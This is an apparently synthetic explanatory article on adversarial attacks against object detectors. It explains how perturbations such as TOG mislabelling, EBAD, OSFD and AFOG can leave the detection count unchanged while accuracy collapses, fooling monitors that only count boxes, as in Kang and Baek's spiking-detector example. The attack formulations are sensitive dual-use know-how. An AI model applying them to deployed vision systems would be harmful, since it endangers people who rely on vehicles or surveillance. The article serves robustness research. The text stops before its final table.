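# Silent Failure of Object Detectors Under Adversarial Attack

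## How object detectors work and how their accuracy is measured

An object detector is a machine-learning model that takes in an image and returns a list of the objects in it. Each entry, called a detection, consists of a box around the object, a class label such as "car" or "person", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Autonomous vehicles, surveillance cameras and industrial inspection systems rely on such lists. Researchers have known since the 2010s that small, deliberately computed changes to an image can ruin a detector's accuracy, often by making detections disappear. Other attacks leave the list about as long as before but make nearly every entry wrong. A safeguard that checks only how many objects the detector reports would miss these attacks.

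*Fluently Lying* (Kang and Baek, 2026) shows this happening on a single image. The image contains five objects, all correctly detected when there is no attack. Kang and Baek attacked two detectors with the same method and the same limit on how much any pixel could change. On YOLOv3-tiny, a small conventional neural network, all five detections vanished. EMS-YOLO, a spiking neural network (one whose units exchange discrete pulses over several time steps), still produced five detections, but they were all on parts of the image with no object, and it missed all five real objects. A monitor that counts EMS-YOLO's detections would have registered five both before and after the attack.

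### From an image to a list of detections

A detector does not produce its final list directly. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, describe the usual process. The network divides the image into grids of several resolutions, and each grid cell proposes boxes for objects whose centre lies inside it. This yields a large number of candidates, far more than there are objects. Candidate $i$ has the form

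$$\hat{o}_i = (b_i^x,\ b_i^y,\ b_i^w,\ b_i^h,\ C_i,\ p_i)$$

The first four numbers give the centre, width and height of the box. $C_i$ is the objectness, the model's estimate of the probability that the box contains a real object of any kind. $p_i$ is a list of probabilities, one for each class the model can detect. Detectors of the YOLO family usually multiply the objectness by the highest class probability to get the confidence score. Some other detectors have no separate objectness and use the class probability alone. Both kinds of score are the model's own estimates, so their calibration (whether detections scored 0.8 are correct 80% of the time) has to be measured separately.

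Two filters then reduce the number of candidates. The first, the confidence threshold, discards every candidate that scores below a fixed value. The second, non-maximum suppression (NMS), removes duplicates, since neighbouring cells often propose nearly the same box for the same car. For each class, NMS keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the boxes that remain, as described in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). NMS does not compare boxes of different classes, so one object can end up with two labels.

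The detection count is the number of detections left after both filters, so it depends on the filter settings as well as the image. Kang and Baek used a confidence threshold of 0.25 and an NMS overlap limit of 0.65, the default for YOLO-type detectors. At that threshold, an attack that lowers a score from 0.9 to 0.3 leaves the count unchanged, but one that lowers it to 0.2 removes the detection. An attack can also add detections. Most candidates lie on background and have very low scores, so the confidence filter normally removes them before the next stage of the system. If an attack raises a few of those scores above the threshold, those candidates enter the list like any other detection.

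Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that may contain objects and then refine and classify them, while one-stage detectors such as YOLO predict boxes and classes in a single pass. DETR and related models, which use the transformer architecture, learn to output one box per object, so they don't need NMS.

### Precision, recall and mean average precision

To score a detector, an evaluator compares its boxes with boxes that people have drawn by hand. The measure of whether a box is in the right place is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted box $P$ and the hand-drawn box $G$ share, divided by the area they cover together:

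$$\text{IoU}(P, G) = \frac{\text{area}(P \cap G)}{\text{area}(P \cup G)}$$

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. A predicted box usually counts as correctly placed if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5, which is fairly lenient. If two boxes are the same size and one is shifted sideways by a third of its width, their IoU is about 0.5; at half a width, it drops to 0.33. The importance of exact position depends on the use. *TIDE* (2020), which introduced a toolbox for sorting detector errors by type, gives tumour detection as a case where the label arguably matters more than the exact position, because a doctor can correct the position by hand.

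A detection counts as a true positive if its IoU with a real object reaches the threshold and its class is correct. Otherwise, it is a false positive. Each real object can be matched to only one detection. *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (2026) describes a matching rule in which the evaluator goes through the detections from most to least confident and counts a second box on an already matched object as a false positive. Precision is the share of detections that are true positives. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found.

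Precision and recall both change with the confidence threshold. Lowering it usually finds more objects but also lets in more mistakes. Average precision does not depend on any one threshold. Suppose a set of test images contains five cars, and the detector's three most confident "car" detections are right, wrong and right. After the first, second and third detections, precision is 1, 1/2 and 2/3, and recall is 1/5, 1/5 and 2/5. Continuing down the ranked list gives a curve of precision against recall, and average precision is the area under it. The mean over all classes is the mean average precision (mAP). *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) gives the two common versions: mAP@50 uses an IoU pass mark of 0.5, and mAP@50:95 averages over pass marks from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Nguyen and colleagues, however, reserve the name mAP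 for an average over several pass marks, so mAP figures from different papers may not be directly comparable.

mAP and the detection count can also be based on different sets of detections, even when they are reported side by side. Kang and Baek counted detections with scores of at least 0.25 but, following the standard protocol for the COCO dataset, computed mAP from every detection with a score of at least 0.001. A correct box with a score of 0.1 therefore adds to the mAP even though the rest of the system never receives it. A very low mAP means that correct boxes are either missing from this longer list or rank below many wrong ones. Precision and recall at the deployed threshold more directly measure the quality of the detections that a planner or an operator receives.

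All of these scores require correct labels, which take a lot of work to produce. *Microsoft COCO* (2014) describes an effort to label more than 2.5 million objects using paid crowd workers. The first stage alone, in which workers only marked which kinds of object each image contained, took about 20,000 hours. The new images from a camera on a moving car have no labels, so the system around the detector cannot compute precision, recall or mAP while it is running. Any monitor has to judge the output by something else, such as the number of detections.

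### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input, usually small, that an attacker computes in order to make the model err. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, state the attacker's problem as follows. Given an image $x$, its correct answer $y$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, find the change $\delta$ that makes the model's error as large as possible within a limit:

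$$\max_{\delta}\ L(x+\delta, \theta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The loss $L$ measures how wrong the model is. For a detector, it normally adds up errors in objectness, box position and class, and an attacker can target any of these. $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows each value to change by at most 8, about 3% of the range. Some studies instead limit the overall size of the change (the $\ell_2$ norm), and those budgets are on a different scale.

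The standard way to search for $\delta$ is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step of it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for every pixel value, the direction of change that raises the loss. The sign function sgn keeps only this direction, so the attack moves every value by the same small amount $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ then brings any change that exceeds the budget back into $S$, the set of allowed changes. To minimise a quantity instead, such as the detector's total confidence, an attacker replaces the plus sign with a minus. In Kang and Baek's main experiments, the attack took 10 steps, each a quarter of the budget. At a budget of 8/255, a pixel value can therefore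 reach its limit in four steps, and the other six let the attack reverse direction where the gradient's sign has changed.

Mądry and colleagues treated PGD as a benchmark because of how consistent its results were on image classifiers. They ran it from as many as 100,000 random starting points around the same image and found that the final losses clustered closely, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no other attack based on gradients alone would raise the loss much higher. A detector can reach a high loss by losing every box or by misplacing every box, so a strong result with PGD does not show which kind of failure will follow.

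Budgets are also hard to compare across attacks. Winter and colleagues found that $\varepsilon$ strictly limits the total change to the image in one published attack, but limits only the change made at each step in another. $\varepsilon$ is also a poor measure of how visible the change is. The attack with the smallest maximum pixel change in their benchmark (7 out of 255) scored worse on a measure of perceived difference than another attack with a budget of 10.

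Computing the gradient that PGD uses requires the model's parameters. An attack with this full access is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that access and must either send images to the detector and study its outputs, or compute the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target. Grey-box attacks fall in between, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. The level of access can greatly change how well an attack works. Winter and colleagues tested an attack from Chow and colleagues' TOG family on two implementations of YOLOv3. On the implementation that came with the attack, mAP fell from 78.7% to 1.9%. On the other, it fell only from 75.8% to 59.5%. White-box results therefore show what a well-informed attacker could do, but they are little guide to how easily an outsider could do it.

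### Three outcomes on the five-object image

Chow and colleagues distinguish attacks by their effect on the detections. Suppression, which they call vanishing, removes detections. Fabrication adds detections of objects that are not there. Mislabelling keeps the boxes in place but changes their classes; in one of their examples, stop signs become umbrellas. Of the three outcomes compared here for an image with five objects, A and C come from Kang and Baek's example, and B is a constructed case in which a mislabelling attack succeeds on all five.

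| Output for the five-object image | Detection count | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack: five correct boxes | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| A: all boxes vanish | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| B: five boxes in place, all with wrong labels | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| C: five boxes moved onto background | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Recall is zero in all three cases, because a true positive must have both the right location and the right class. The detection count drops when the boxes vanish, but in the other two cases it is the same as in normal operation. Outcome C is equivalent to suppressing five real objects and fabricating five false ones. An ordinary fabrication attack instead produces many more detections, so a monitor with an upper limit on the count could catch it.

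The errors differ in kind. *Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection* (Adeniji, 2026) gives the cut-offs for the TIDE toolbox. A box with an IoU of at least 0.5 and the wrong class is a classification error, and a box with an IoU below 0.1 against every real object is a background error. Outcome B contains five classification errors, while outcome C contains five background errors and five missed objects. A box that slid only partway off its object, to an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5, would be a localisation error if its class were still right. Winter and colleagues use a simpler test that treats all classes as one and checks only whether the boxes are in the right places. By that test, outcome B is perfect and the other two score zero. Neither the error types nor the simpler test identifies which part of the network went wrong. *What's in the Black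 Box?* (2022) traces most of TIDE's localisation errors to the part of the detector that assigns classes.

A silent failure is a fall in accuracy during which the monitor in use raises no alarm. The last part of the definition matters, since the same output can be silent for one monitor and obvious to another. Take a monitor that raises an alarm when the count drops below three. It catches the vanished boxes and misses both the wrong labels and the moved boxes. A monitor that compares box positions with those in the previous video frame might catch the moved boxes but would miss the wrong labels, and one that only limits the maximum count would miss all three. (Engineers of dependable systems sometimes use "silent failure" for a system that stops producing any output, which is closer to outcome A.)

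Kang and Baek sometimes describe the wrong detections as indistinguishable from correct operation, but they also report that these detections had lower confidence and smaller boxes than normal ones. Their example is a silent failure for a monitor that counts detections. Whether it would also be silent for a monitor that tracks confidence or box size depends on the monitor's alarm limits and on how much those quantities vary between ordinary images.

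## How an attack can keep the detections and make them wrong

Training adjusts a detector's parameters to reduce its loss, a single number that measures its errors on labelled images. An attacker leaves the parameters fixed and adjusts the image instead. *TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea to build attacks with very different effects from the same loss. The loss has separate terms for whether an object is present, where it is and what it is, and an attack's effect depends largely on which terms the attacker uses and whether the attacker raises or lowers them. An alarm that goes off when the number of detections is unusually high or low would catch some of these attacks at once, but others leave the number almost unchanged.

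### The three terms of the loss

Suppose a detector has $N$ candidate boxes, and the set $\mathcal{O}$ contains those that belong to real objects. The three terms, as Winter and colleagues define them, are

$$L_{\text{obj}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[y_i \log \hat{o}_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-\hat{o}_i)\right]$$

$$L_{\text{loc}} = \sum_{i\in\mathcal{O}} \sum_{k=1}^{4} s\big(b_{ik}-\hat{b}_{ik}\big)$$

$$L_{\text{cls}} = -\sum_{i\in\mathcal{O}}\ \sum_{c} y_i^{(c)} \log \hat{p}_i^{(c)}$$

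In the objectness term, $y_i$ is 1 if candidate $i$ contains an object and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{o}_i$ is the detector's estimate of $y_i$. The location term compares the four numbers of each predicted box with the true ones, using the smooth L1 penalty $s$, which grows with the square of small errors and in proportion to large ones. The class term is small when the detector gives the correct class a high probability. Training minimises a weighted sum of all three terms.

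Only the objectness term covers all $N$ candidates, most of which lie on background, so an attacker who targets this term can raise or lower scores anywhere in the image. The other two terms cover only candidates on real objects. An attacker can use them to make a box's position or label wrong, but cannot use them to directly add boxes on an empty road.

In a follow-up study, Chow and colleagues built two opposite attacks from the objectness term alone. Both use the false target that the image contains no objects. Every $y_i$ is then 0, and the term reduces to

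$$L_{\text{obj}}(x', \emptyset) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log(1-\hat{o}_i)$$

This sum is near zero when every objectness estimate is near 0, and it grows without limit as the estimates approach 1. Reducing it makes the detections vanish, while increasing it fills the image with false ones. The two attacks differ only in the sign of the step, and a monitor with upper and lower limits should detect either.

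The class term can also change the count. Suppose a candidate box on a car has an objectness of 0.95 and a "car" probability of 0.9, which gives a confidence score of about 0.86. If the attack lowers the "car" probability to 0.2 and no other class rises above that, the score falls to 0.19, and a confidence threshold of 0.25 removes the box. If the attack also raises "bus" to 0.8, the score is 0.76 and the box stays, with the wrong label. An attacker who wants to keep the count therefore has to raise the probability of a wrong class as well as lower that of the right one.

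### Mislabelling

TOG's mislabelling attack uses a wrong answer of this kind as its target. The attacker starts from the detector's output on the clean image, so the attack needs no human labels. The attacker keeps every box, replaces its class label with a wrong one, and changes the image to reduce the full loss against this altered list. The objectness term keeps scores high for the listed boxes and low for the background, and the location term holds the boxes in place. These two terms keep the number of detections stable, and only the class term pushes the output towards an error. Chow and colleagues describe the original boxes as camouflage for the attack.

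The attack used one of two wrong labels: the class that the detector rated second most likely or the one it rated least likely. The main test used PASCAL VOC, a standard dataset with 20 classes, on which a YOLOv3 detector scored an mAP of 83.43% without an attack. The second-most-likely labels cut this to 4.58%, and the least-likely labels cut it to 1.73%. The attack took ten steps and could change each pixel value by at most 0.031 of the brightness range, about 8/255. Two versions of SSD, another one-stage detector, fell below 3% with either choice of label.

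In the follow-up study, Chow and colleagues measured directly whether the boxes stayed, which an mAP near zero does not show. They counted the detections of YOLOv3, SSD512 and Faster R-CNN at a range of confidence thresholds, and under the mislabelling attacks the counts were almost the same as on clean images. They also measured the share of originally detected objects that kept a correctly placed box but received a wrong label. With the least-likely class as the target, this share was close to 100% for all five detectors, although fewer than 80% of the objects took the exact label the attacker had chosen. A monitor that counts detections would therefore miss the failure across a whole test set.

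The wrong labels can also have high confidence scores. In one image of a person on a bicycle, the detector labelled both the person and the bicycle as buses with at least 95% confidence. An attacker can limit the errors to one class, too. In the attack that made the detector label stop signs as umbrellas, it still labelled the person and the car in the example images correctly.

A later test of the same attacks found losses that were still large but well short of the original figures. When Winter and colleagues ran the attacks on the YOLOv3 implementation that came with TOG, mAP fell from 78.7% to 20.5% with the second-most-likely labels and to 16.4% with the least-likely labels.

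TOG needs the parameters of the detector under attack. Two later mislabelling attacks, CAA and EBAD, instead compute the perturbation on several substitute detectors, called surrogates, because a change that fools all of them is more likely to fool an unfamiliar one. In the form given by Nguyen and colleagues, the attacker minimises a weighted sum of the attack losses on $M$ surrogates:

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\alpha_m\, L_{\text{adv}}(x+\delta, y; \Theta_m), \qquad \sum_{m=1}^{M}\alpha_m = 1$$

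EBAD improves on fixed weights by sending images to the victim detector and using the loss the detector returns to refine the attack. An outsider would rarely have access to that loss, so Winter and colleagues classify EBAD as a grey-box attack.

CAA exploits the fact that detectors learn which objects tend to appear together. It relabels both the target and the "helper" objects that usually accompany it, and some related attacks choose labels that fit together so that they pass context checks. Changing the context can also add detections. Winter and colleagues note that CAA sometimes produces spurious ones, so it probably keeps the number of detections less constant than EBAD does.

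### Moving the box

An attack can also leave a detection's label unchanged but misplace its box. ShiftAttack, as Winter and colleagues describe it, raises the scores of an object's badly placed candidate boxes above those of the good ones. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then keeps a badly placed box and deletes the good one as a duplicate.

Suppose a detector produces two candidate boxes for a car, both the same size as the true box, which is 100 pixels wide. The first is 20 pixels too far to the right and has an IoU of 0.67 with the true box, so it counts as correct under the usual pass mark of 0.5. The second is 35 pixels too far to the right, and its IoU of 0.48 is just too low. The IoU between the two candidates is 0.74, so NMS with a limit of 0.65 keeps only the higher-scoring one. If an attack makes the second box score higher than the first, the detector still reports one car, but an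 evaluator records one missed object and one false detection. If the two candidates overlapped by less than the limit, NMS would keep both and the count would go up by one.

An object counts towards ShiftAttack's success rate only if it has lost its correct box and a wrong box with the right label still overlaps it. The practical harm is less certain, because a braking system might still respond correctly to a box that fails the benchmark with an IoU of 0.48. The shift is also much smaller than in the EMS-YOLO example, where the boxes ended up on background. Winter and colleagues list no public code for ShiftAttack and did not include it in their tests.

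RAP, an older attack on Faster R-CNN, targets box positions more directly by pushing the proposed regions towards large offsets from their objects. But it also lowers their objectness, so some of the displaced boxes are likely to fall below the threshold, reducing the number of detections.

### Fabrication

Fabrication attacks add boxes. Chow and colleagues count such an attack as successful on an image if the detector reports more objects than it did before, so every success raises the number that a count monitor tracks. The monitor raises an alarm only if that number exceeds its upper limit, and a few extra boxes on a busy street could stay within normal variation.

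Daedalus produces a very dense set of false detections across the image. It raises the confidence of candidate boxes and shrinks them so that they overlap too little for NMS to remove them. For example, two square boxes 100 pixels wide, with centres 20 pixels apart, have an IoU of 0.67, so an NMS limit of 0.65 removes one of them. If both shrink to 40 pixels around the same centres, their IoU falls to 0.33 and both survive. Raising the NMS limit would not help, because NMS would then remove even fewer boxes.

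Phantom Sponges also works through NMS, but it aims to slow the detector down by adding many candidates for non-existent objects, which NMS then has to process. A single perturbation works on every image and is meant to preserve the correct detections. In Winter and colleagues' tests, it reduced YOLOv3's mAP only from 75.8% to 63.7%. This is almost the reverse of a silent failure, since the count changes a great deal and the real objects mostly remain in the list. A monitor that tracks processing time might also detect the attack.

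### Attacks with no chosen outcome

Many attacks only try to make the output wrong. Winter and colleagues call their result "random output". TOG's untargeted version increases the full loss, measured against the detector's own output on the clean image. Removing, moving, mislabelling or inventing a box can each raise that loss, and the objective does not constrain the number of boxes.

The same untargeted attack can produce false detections on one image and no detections on another. Chow and colleagues show its effect on four images with the same Faster R-CNN detector. On three of them, the detector reported false objects and none of the real ones. On the fourth, which showed two cats, it reported nothing. Kang and Baek found a similar difference between detectors, with YOLOv3-tiny losing its boxes and EMS-YOLO keeping as many as before. A monitor that counts detections could therefore catch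 an untargeted attack on some images and miss it on others. The untargeted attack cut the mAP of five detectors on VOC to between 0.4% and 2.6%, but scores that low can come from either an empty list or a full list of wrong boxes.

Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion (OSFD) is a more recent attack of this type. It targets the features from which the network computes its boxes and labels. It weakens the features that matter most for the objects and amplifies those around them, which creates false detections. Winter and colleagues found that OSFD was the most effective of the attacks they tested and transferred best to other detectors.

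### Scoring location and class separately

The benchmark by Winter and colleagues at the French research organisation CEA is the broadest current comparison of these attacks under the same conditions. It tests seven detectors trained on COCO, using VOC 2007 images and an IoU threshold of 0.5. Because mAP combines location and classification errors, the benchmark also scores each type separately.

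The first, $\text{AP}_{\text{loc}}$, is the location-only test mentioned earlier: average precision with all classes merged into one. The other is the classification success ratio (CSR). For each real object, the evaluator takes the highest-scoring detection that overlaps it sufficiently and checks the label. CSR is the share of all real objects that pass:

$$\text{CSR} = \frac{\sum_{c} TP_c}{N_{GT}}$$

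Here $TP_c$ is the number of objects of class $c$ detected in the right place with the right label, and $N_{GT}$ is the number of real objects.

On the image with five objects, both scores are 1 without an attack. If all five labels are wrong, $\text{AP}_{\text{loc}}$ stays at 1 and CSR falls to 0. Both scores are 0 if the boxes vanish or if all five move onto background. The two scores can therefore be used to identify mislabelling, but not to tell an empty output from five misplaced boxes. If the five correct detections remain but 20 false boxes outrank them, CSR is still 1, while $\text{AP}_{\text{loc}}$ as usually computed falls to 5/25, or 0.2.

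The benchmark does not report detection counts, so the last column of this table is inferred from the scores and how each attack works.

| Attack on YOLOv3 | Intended outcome | mAP (%) | AP_loc (%) | CSR (%) | Likely effect on the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75.8 | 79.6 | 85.8 | – |
| EBAD | Mislabelling | 19.3 | 64.1 | 42.0 | Small |
| CAA | Mislabelling | 6.0 | 38.1 | 27.6 | Unclear, some extra boxes |
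| OSFD | None chosen | 6.6 | 5.2 | 25.6 | Unclear, many false boxes |
| Phantom Sponges | Fabrication | 63.7 | 71.6 | 76.0 | Large increase |

EBAD left most of the boxes in place but changed many of their labels. It cut mAP by 74.5% and CSR by 51.0% relative to the clean scores, but $\text{AP}_{\text{loc}}$ by only 19.5%. Average precision cannot exceed the share of objects found, so at least 64% of the objects still had a well-placed box. Only 42% had a well-placed box with the right label. mAP fell further than CSR partly because a wrong label counts twice in mAP, as a missed object in the true class and a false detection in the predicted class.

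This is good evidence that output persisted under EBAD, but a deployed system could report fewer boxes, because some of the surviving ones could score below its confidence threshold. EBAD also left many labels intact, even when its budget rose from 10 to 50 out of 255, which moved CSR only from 42.1% to 41.7%. One possible reason is that EBAD measures success on a single chosen object in each image.

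OSFD shows the opposite pattern, with a 93.5% drop in $\text{AP}_{\text{loc}}$ and a 70.2% drop in CSR. Simple suppression is unlikely to explain this. A quarter of the objects (25.6%) still had a well-placed box with the right label. If OSFD had only deleted the other boxes, the remaining boxes would have been mostly correct, and $\text{AP}_{\text{loc}}$ would have been roughly 25% instead of 5.2%. Assuming that both scores come from the same list of detections, precision was at most about 20% (5.2/25.6) by the point in the ranking where the detector had found a quarter of the objects, so at least about four in five boxes up to that point were false.

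Some of those false boxes may be duplicates on real objects, because merging the classes turns a second box with a different label into an error. The calculation also says nothing about how many boxes would pass a deployed threshold. It does show that OSFD left YOLOv3 with plenty of wrong output, so a monitor with only a lower limit on the count could easily miss the attack. The same attack had a similar effect on Faster R-CNN, where $\text{AP}_{\text{loc}}$ fell by 95.2% and CSR by 66.0%, and on DETR, where the drops were 93.9% and 66.7%. (The separate location and class results for two other detectors, FCOS and Mask R-CNN, are identical in every column, which suggests a copying error.)

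Winter and colleagues' work on adversarial training, in which a detector learns from attacked images, suggests that location errors and class errors come from partly different weaknesses. Even extra training on ordinary VOC images raised YOLOv3's CSR under a weak EBAD attack from 42.1% to 60.9%, but $\text{AP}_{\text{loc}}$ under OSFD stayed at 5.2%. Training on strong EBAD images gave an mAP of 66.0% against that attack but only 49.4% against OSFD. Training on OSFD images gave 69.1% against OSFD and 53.5% against strong EBAD. A mixture of three parts OSFD to one part EBAD gave 68.9% against OSFD and 64.8% against strong EBAD, but lowered mAP on clean images by about three points. An attacker who optimised against the retrained detector might do better.

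### Transfer to other detectors

If an attacker cannot access a detector, fooling its count monitor requires an attack built on a substitute model that also causes errors on the target without changing the number of detections. TOG's mislabelling attacks transfer poorly. On the second YOLOv3 implementation, where the untargeted attack had lost most of its effect, they did even less damage, reducing mAP only from 75.8% to about 70%.

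The type of error can also change when an attack transfers to another detector. Chow and colleagues computed attacks on SSD300 for one image and tried them on other detectors. On the closely related SSD512, the attack meant to mislabel objects as the least-likely class made the detector fabricate objects instead, and the attack using the second-most-likely class failed. One image is weak evidence, but it illustrates a difficulty for the attacker, since a perturbation designed to preserve the number of detections on one detector may increase it on another.

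Newer attacks transfer better, though unevenly. In Winter and colleagues' benchmark, OSFD computed on YOLOv3 cut DETR's mAP by 89.5% and that of YOLOX, a more recent YOLO model, by 84.3%. EBAD computed on YOLOv3 cut DETR's mAP by 53.9% but YOLOX's by only 12.1%. The most resistant detector was DINO, a modern transformer-based model. CAA, EBAD and Phantom Sponges each reduced its mAP by less than 5%. OSFD reduced it by 27.3% when computed on YOLOv3 and by 40.2% when computed on Mask R-CNN. The larger drop may be because the benchmark's Mask R-CNN extracts its features with a Swin transformer, as DINO does.

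Despite these results, DINO can fail against an attacker with full access. In *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, Yahn, Tekin and colleagues attacked twelve transformer detectors directly. Their method, AFOG, attacks the box and class predictions together and learns which parts of the image to change most. On COCO, it reduced the mAP of a DINO model with a Swin backbone from 56.8% to 7.3% in ten steps and with the same budget as TOG. DETA, which kept the most accuracy, still fell from 62.9% to 25.6%.

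AFOG also has a fabrication mode, which treats the detector's many low-scoring predictions as real objects and raises their scores. This mode does not depend on NMS, and it cut the mAP of another transformer detector, AlignDETR, from 51.4% to 1.4%. The general version of AFOG does not aim for a particular number of detections, and in one of its failed attempts the detector produced many false boxes around a distant person.

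However, AFOG's perturbations are fragile. Winter and colleagues tested the attack on DETR and measured an mAP of 13.2% at the image size the attack used. When they resized the attacked images to their original dimensions, mAP recovered to 66.6%. A camera system that rescales images before detection could undo much of the attack by accident.

Computation time also limits attacks on live video. TOG's mislabelling attack took about one second per image on YOLOv3, compared with 0.03 seconds for ordinary detection. In Winter and colleagues' tests, EBAD needed 17 seconds per image, OSFD 44 and CAA 84. Nguyen and colleagues say traffic monitoring requires at least ten frames per second. Universal perturbations avoid the delay because the attacker computes them once and adds them to every image. However, the universal versions of TOG suppress or fabricate detections, and Phantom Sponges fabricates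 them, so all of them change the number of detections. A universal version of TOG's mislabelling attack is harder to construct because the attack needs the boxes from each image as its target. Computation time matters much less for attacks on stored photographs or satellite images.

### Patches and physical attacks

A physical attack changes the scene in front of the sensor and needs no access to the digital image. Most of the physical attacks in Winter and colleagues' survey hide objects from the detector, often with printed patches or patterned clothing, but some cause it to mislabel objects. ShapeShifter alters stop signs so that detectors mislabel them, and Universal Physical Camouflage uses patterns on clothing to push a detector towards a chosen class. The CEA benchmark leaves out physical attacks because lighting, camera angle and print quality are hard to standardise.

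A patch can make a detector miss real objects and report false ones at the same time. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) attacked a detector that finds ships in radar images. Their patch darkens part of the image around a ship. They hope a radar jammer could reproduce this effect, but they tested it only digitally, on 100 images. The share of ships missed rose from 4.0% to 41.3%, false alarms rose from 0.043 to 1.021 per image, and mAP@50 fell from 97.9% to 37.2%. They also report that some ships were still detected, but with much lower confidence. Mislabelling was impossible because the dataset contains only ships.

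The change in the count depends on how many ships are in view. If both error rates are the same for any number of ships, the average number of detections would rise from 1.0 to 1.6 for an image with one ship and fall from 2.9 to 2.8 for an image with three. In the second case, a monitor that tracks the average would show almost no change, although the detector misses about two ships in five and reports roughly one false ship per image. A monitor that checks each image separately might still record wider swings around that average.

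## The spiking detector that kept its detection count while accuracy collapsed

The five-object image comes from a larger experiment, which Kang and Baek released as a preprint in April 2026. They attacked four spiking detectors and the conventional detectors they are based on, using 1,000 photographs from COCO. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the mAP of the spiking detector EMS-YOLO fell from 0.528 to 0.042, but it lost only 29.0% of its detections. The conventional YOLOv3-tiny lost 99.6%. Kang and Baek designed the attack to lower the detector's confidence, which normally removes boxes.

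They used the name Quality Corruption for this combination of surviving detections and collapsed accuracy, and they suggest it depends on the kind of arithmetic a detector runs on. The figures show that a monitor that tracks the total detection count could miss a near-total loss of accuracy. Their arithmetic explanation is less certain, because stronger versions of the attack removed most of EMS-YOLO's detections too.

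### How a spiking detector works

A unit in a conventional network passes on a number, such as 0.37. A unit in a spiking network passes on either a pulse or nothing, and it does this at each of several time steps. Su, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Directly-Trained Spiking Neural Networks for Object Detection*, introduced EMS-YOLO and describe its units by a membrane potential $V$, a running total that leaks away over time:

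$$V^{t+1} = \tau V^{t}(1-X^{t}) + I^{t+1}, \qquad X^{t+1} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } V^{t+1} \ge V_{\text{th}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$I$ is the weighted sum of the incoming pulses, $\tau$ is the share of the potential that remains after one step, and $X$ is the output. Once the potential reaches the threshold $V_{\text{th}}$, the unit emits a pulse and its potential returns to zero.

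Suppose the threshold is 1, $\tau$ is 0.5 and the input is 0.6 at every step. The potential goes from 0.6 to 0.9 to 1.05, so the unit fires at the third step. If the input is 0.59, the unit still fires at the third step and its output does not change. If the input is 0.57, the potential reaches only 0.9975 at the third step and the unit fires one step later. Small changes to an image therefore affect only the units that are close to their threshold. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, identify these units as the main weakness of spiking networks under attack.

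Pulses save energy because a unit only adds up the weights of the pulses it receives, without multiplying them. In the chip technology that Su and colleagues used for their estimates, an addition takes 0.9 picojoules and a multiplication with addition takes 4.6. They estimated that EMS-YOLO uses 5.83 times less energy than a conventional network with the same architecture. EMS-YOLO receives the same photograph at every time step. Its detection head, adapted from YOLOv3-tiny, reads the membrane potentials at the last step and converts them into boxes and scores.

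The other three spiking detectors in the experiment were SpikeYOLO, SpikingYOLOX and Advanced SpikingYOLOX. Their pulses can take more than two values, such as the integers from 0 to 4. Kang and Baek set three conditions for running a detector on the most energy-efficient chips: pulses must be binary, the arithmetic must use only addition, and the detector must not multiply dense matrices. Only EMS-YOLO meets all three. Kang and Baek therefore call it "hardware-deployable", but acknowledge that the classification is their own and not an industry standard.

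### Comparing lost detections with lost accuracy

Kang and Baek used two measures. The detection rate reduction (DRR) is the percentage of detections that an attack removes:

$$\text{DRR} = \left(1 - \frac{N_{\text{adv}}}{N_{\text{clean}}}\right) \times 100$$

$N_{\text{clean}}$ and $N_{\text{adv}}$ are the detection counts before and after the attack. The Quality Corruption Index (QCI) subtracts this from the percentage of mAP that the attack removes:

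$$\text{QCI} = \left(1 - \frac{\text{mAP}_{\text{adv}}}{\text{mAP}_{\text{clean}}}\right) \times 100 - \text{DRR}$$

For EMS-YOLO at 8/255, QCI is 92.0 − 29.0 = 63.0. A value near zero would mean the detector lost detections and accuracy in the same proportion.

On the five-object image, YOLOv3-tiny lost all its accuracy and all its detections, so its QCI would be 100 − 100, or 0. EMS-YOLO lost all its accuracy but kept five detections, so its QCI would be 100 − 0, or 100. If an attack instead replaced the five correct boxes with 20 false ones, the number of detections would quadruple, making DRR −300 and QCI 400. An ordinary upper limit on the count would catch this attack, yet its QCI is four times that of the attack that left the count at five. A high QCI therefore indicates a preserved count only if DRR is close to zero. Kang and Baek's description of Quality Corruption does require a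 low DRR, but they set no cut-off for either measure.

QCI can't be used to tell a harmless attack from one that removes every detection, since both score zero. Like mAP, it requires labelled images, so an engineer can use it to test a detector but not to monitor one.

### Results at different budgets

All attacks in this table used 10-step PGD. Those in the rows marked $\ell_2$ limit the overall size of the change to the image.

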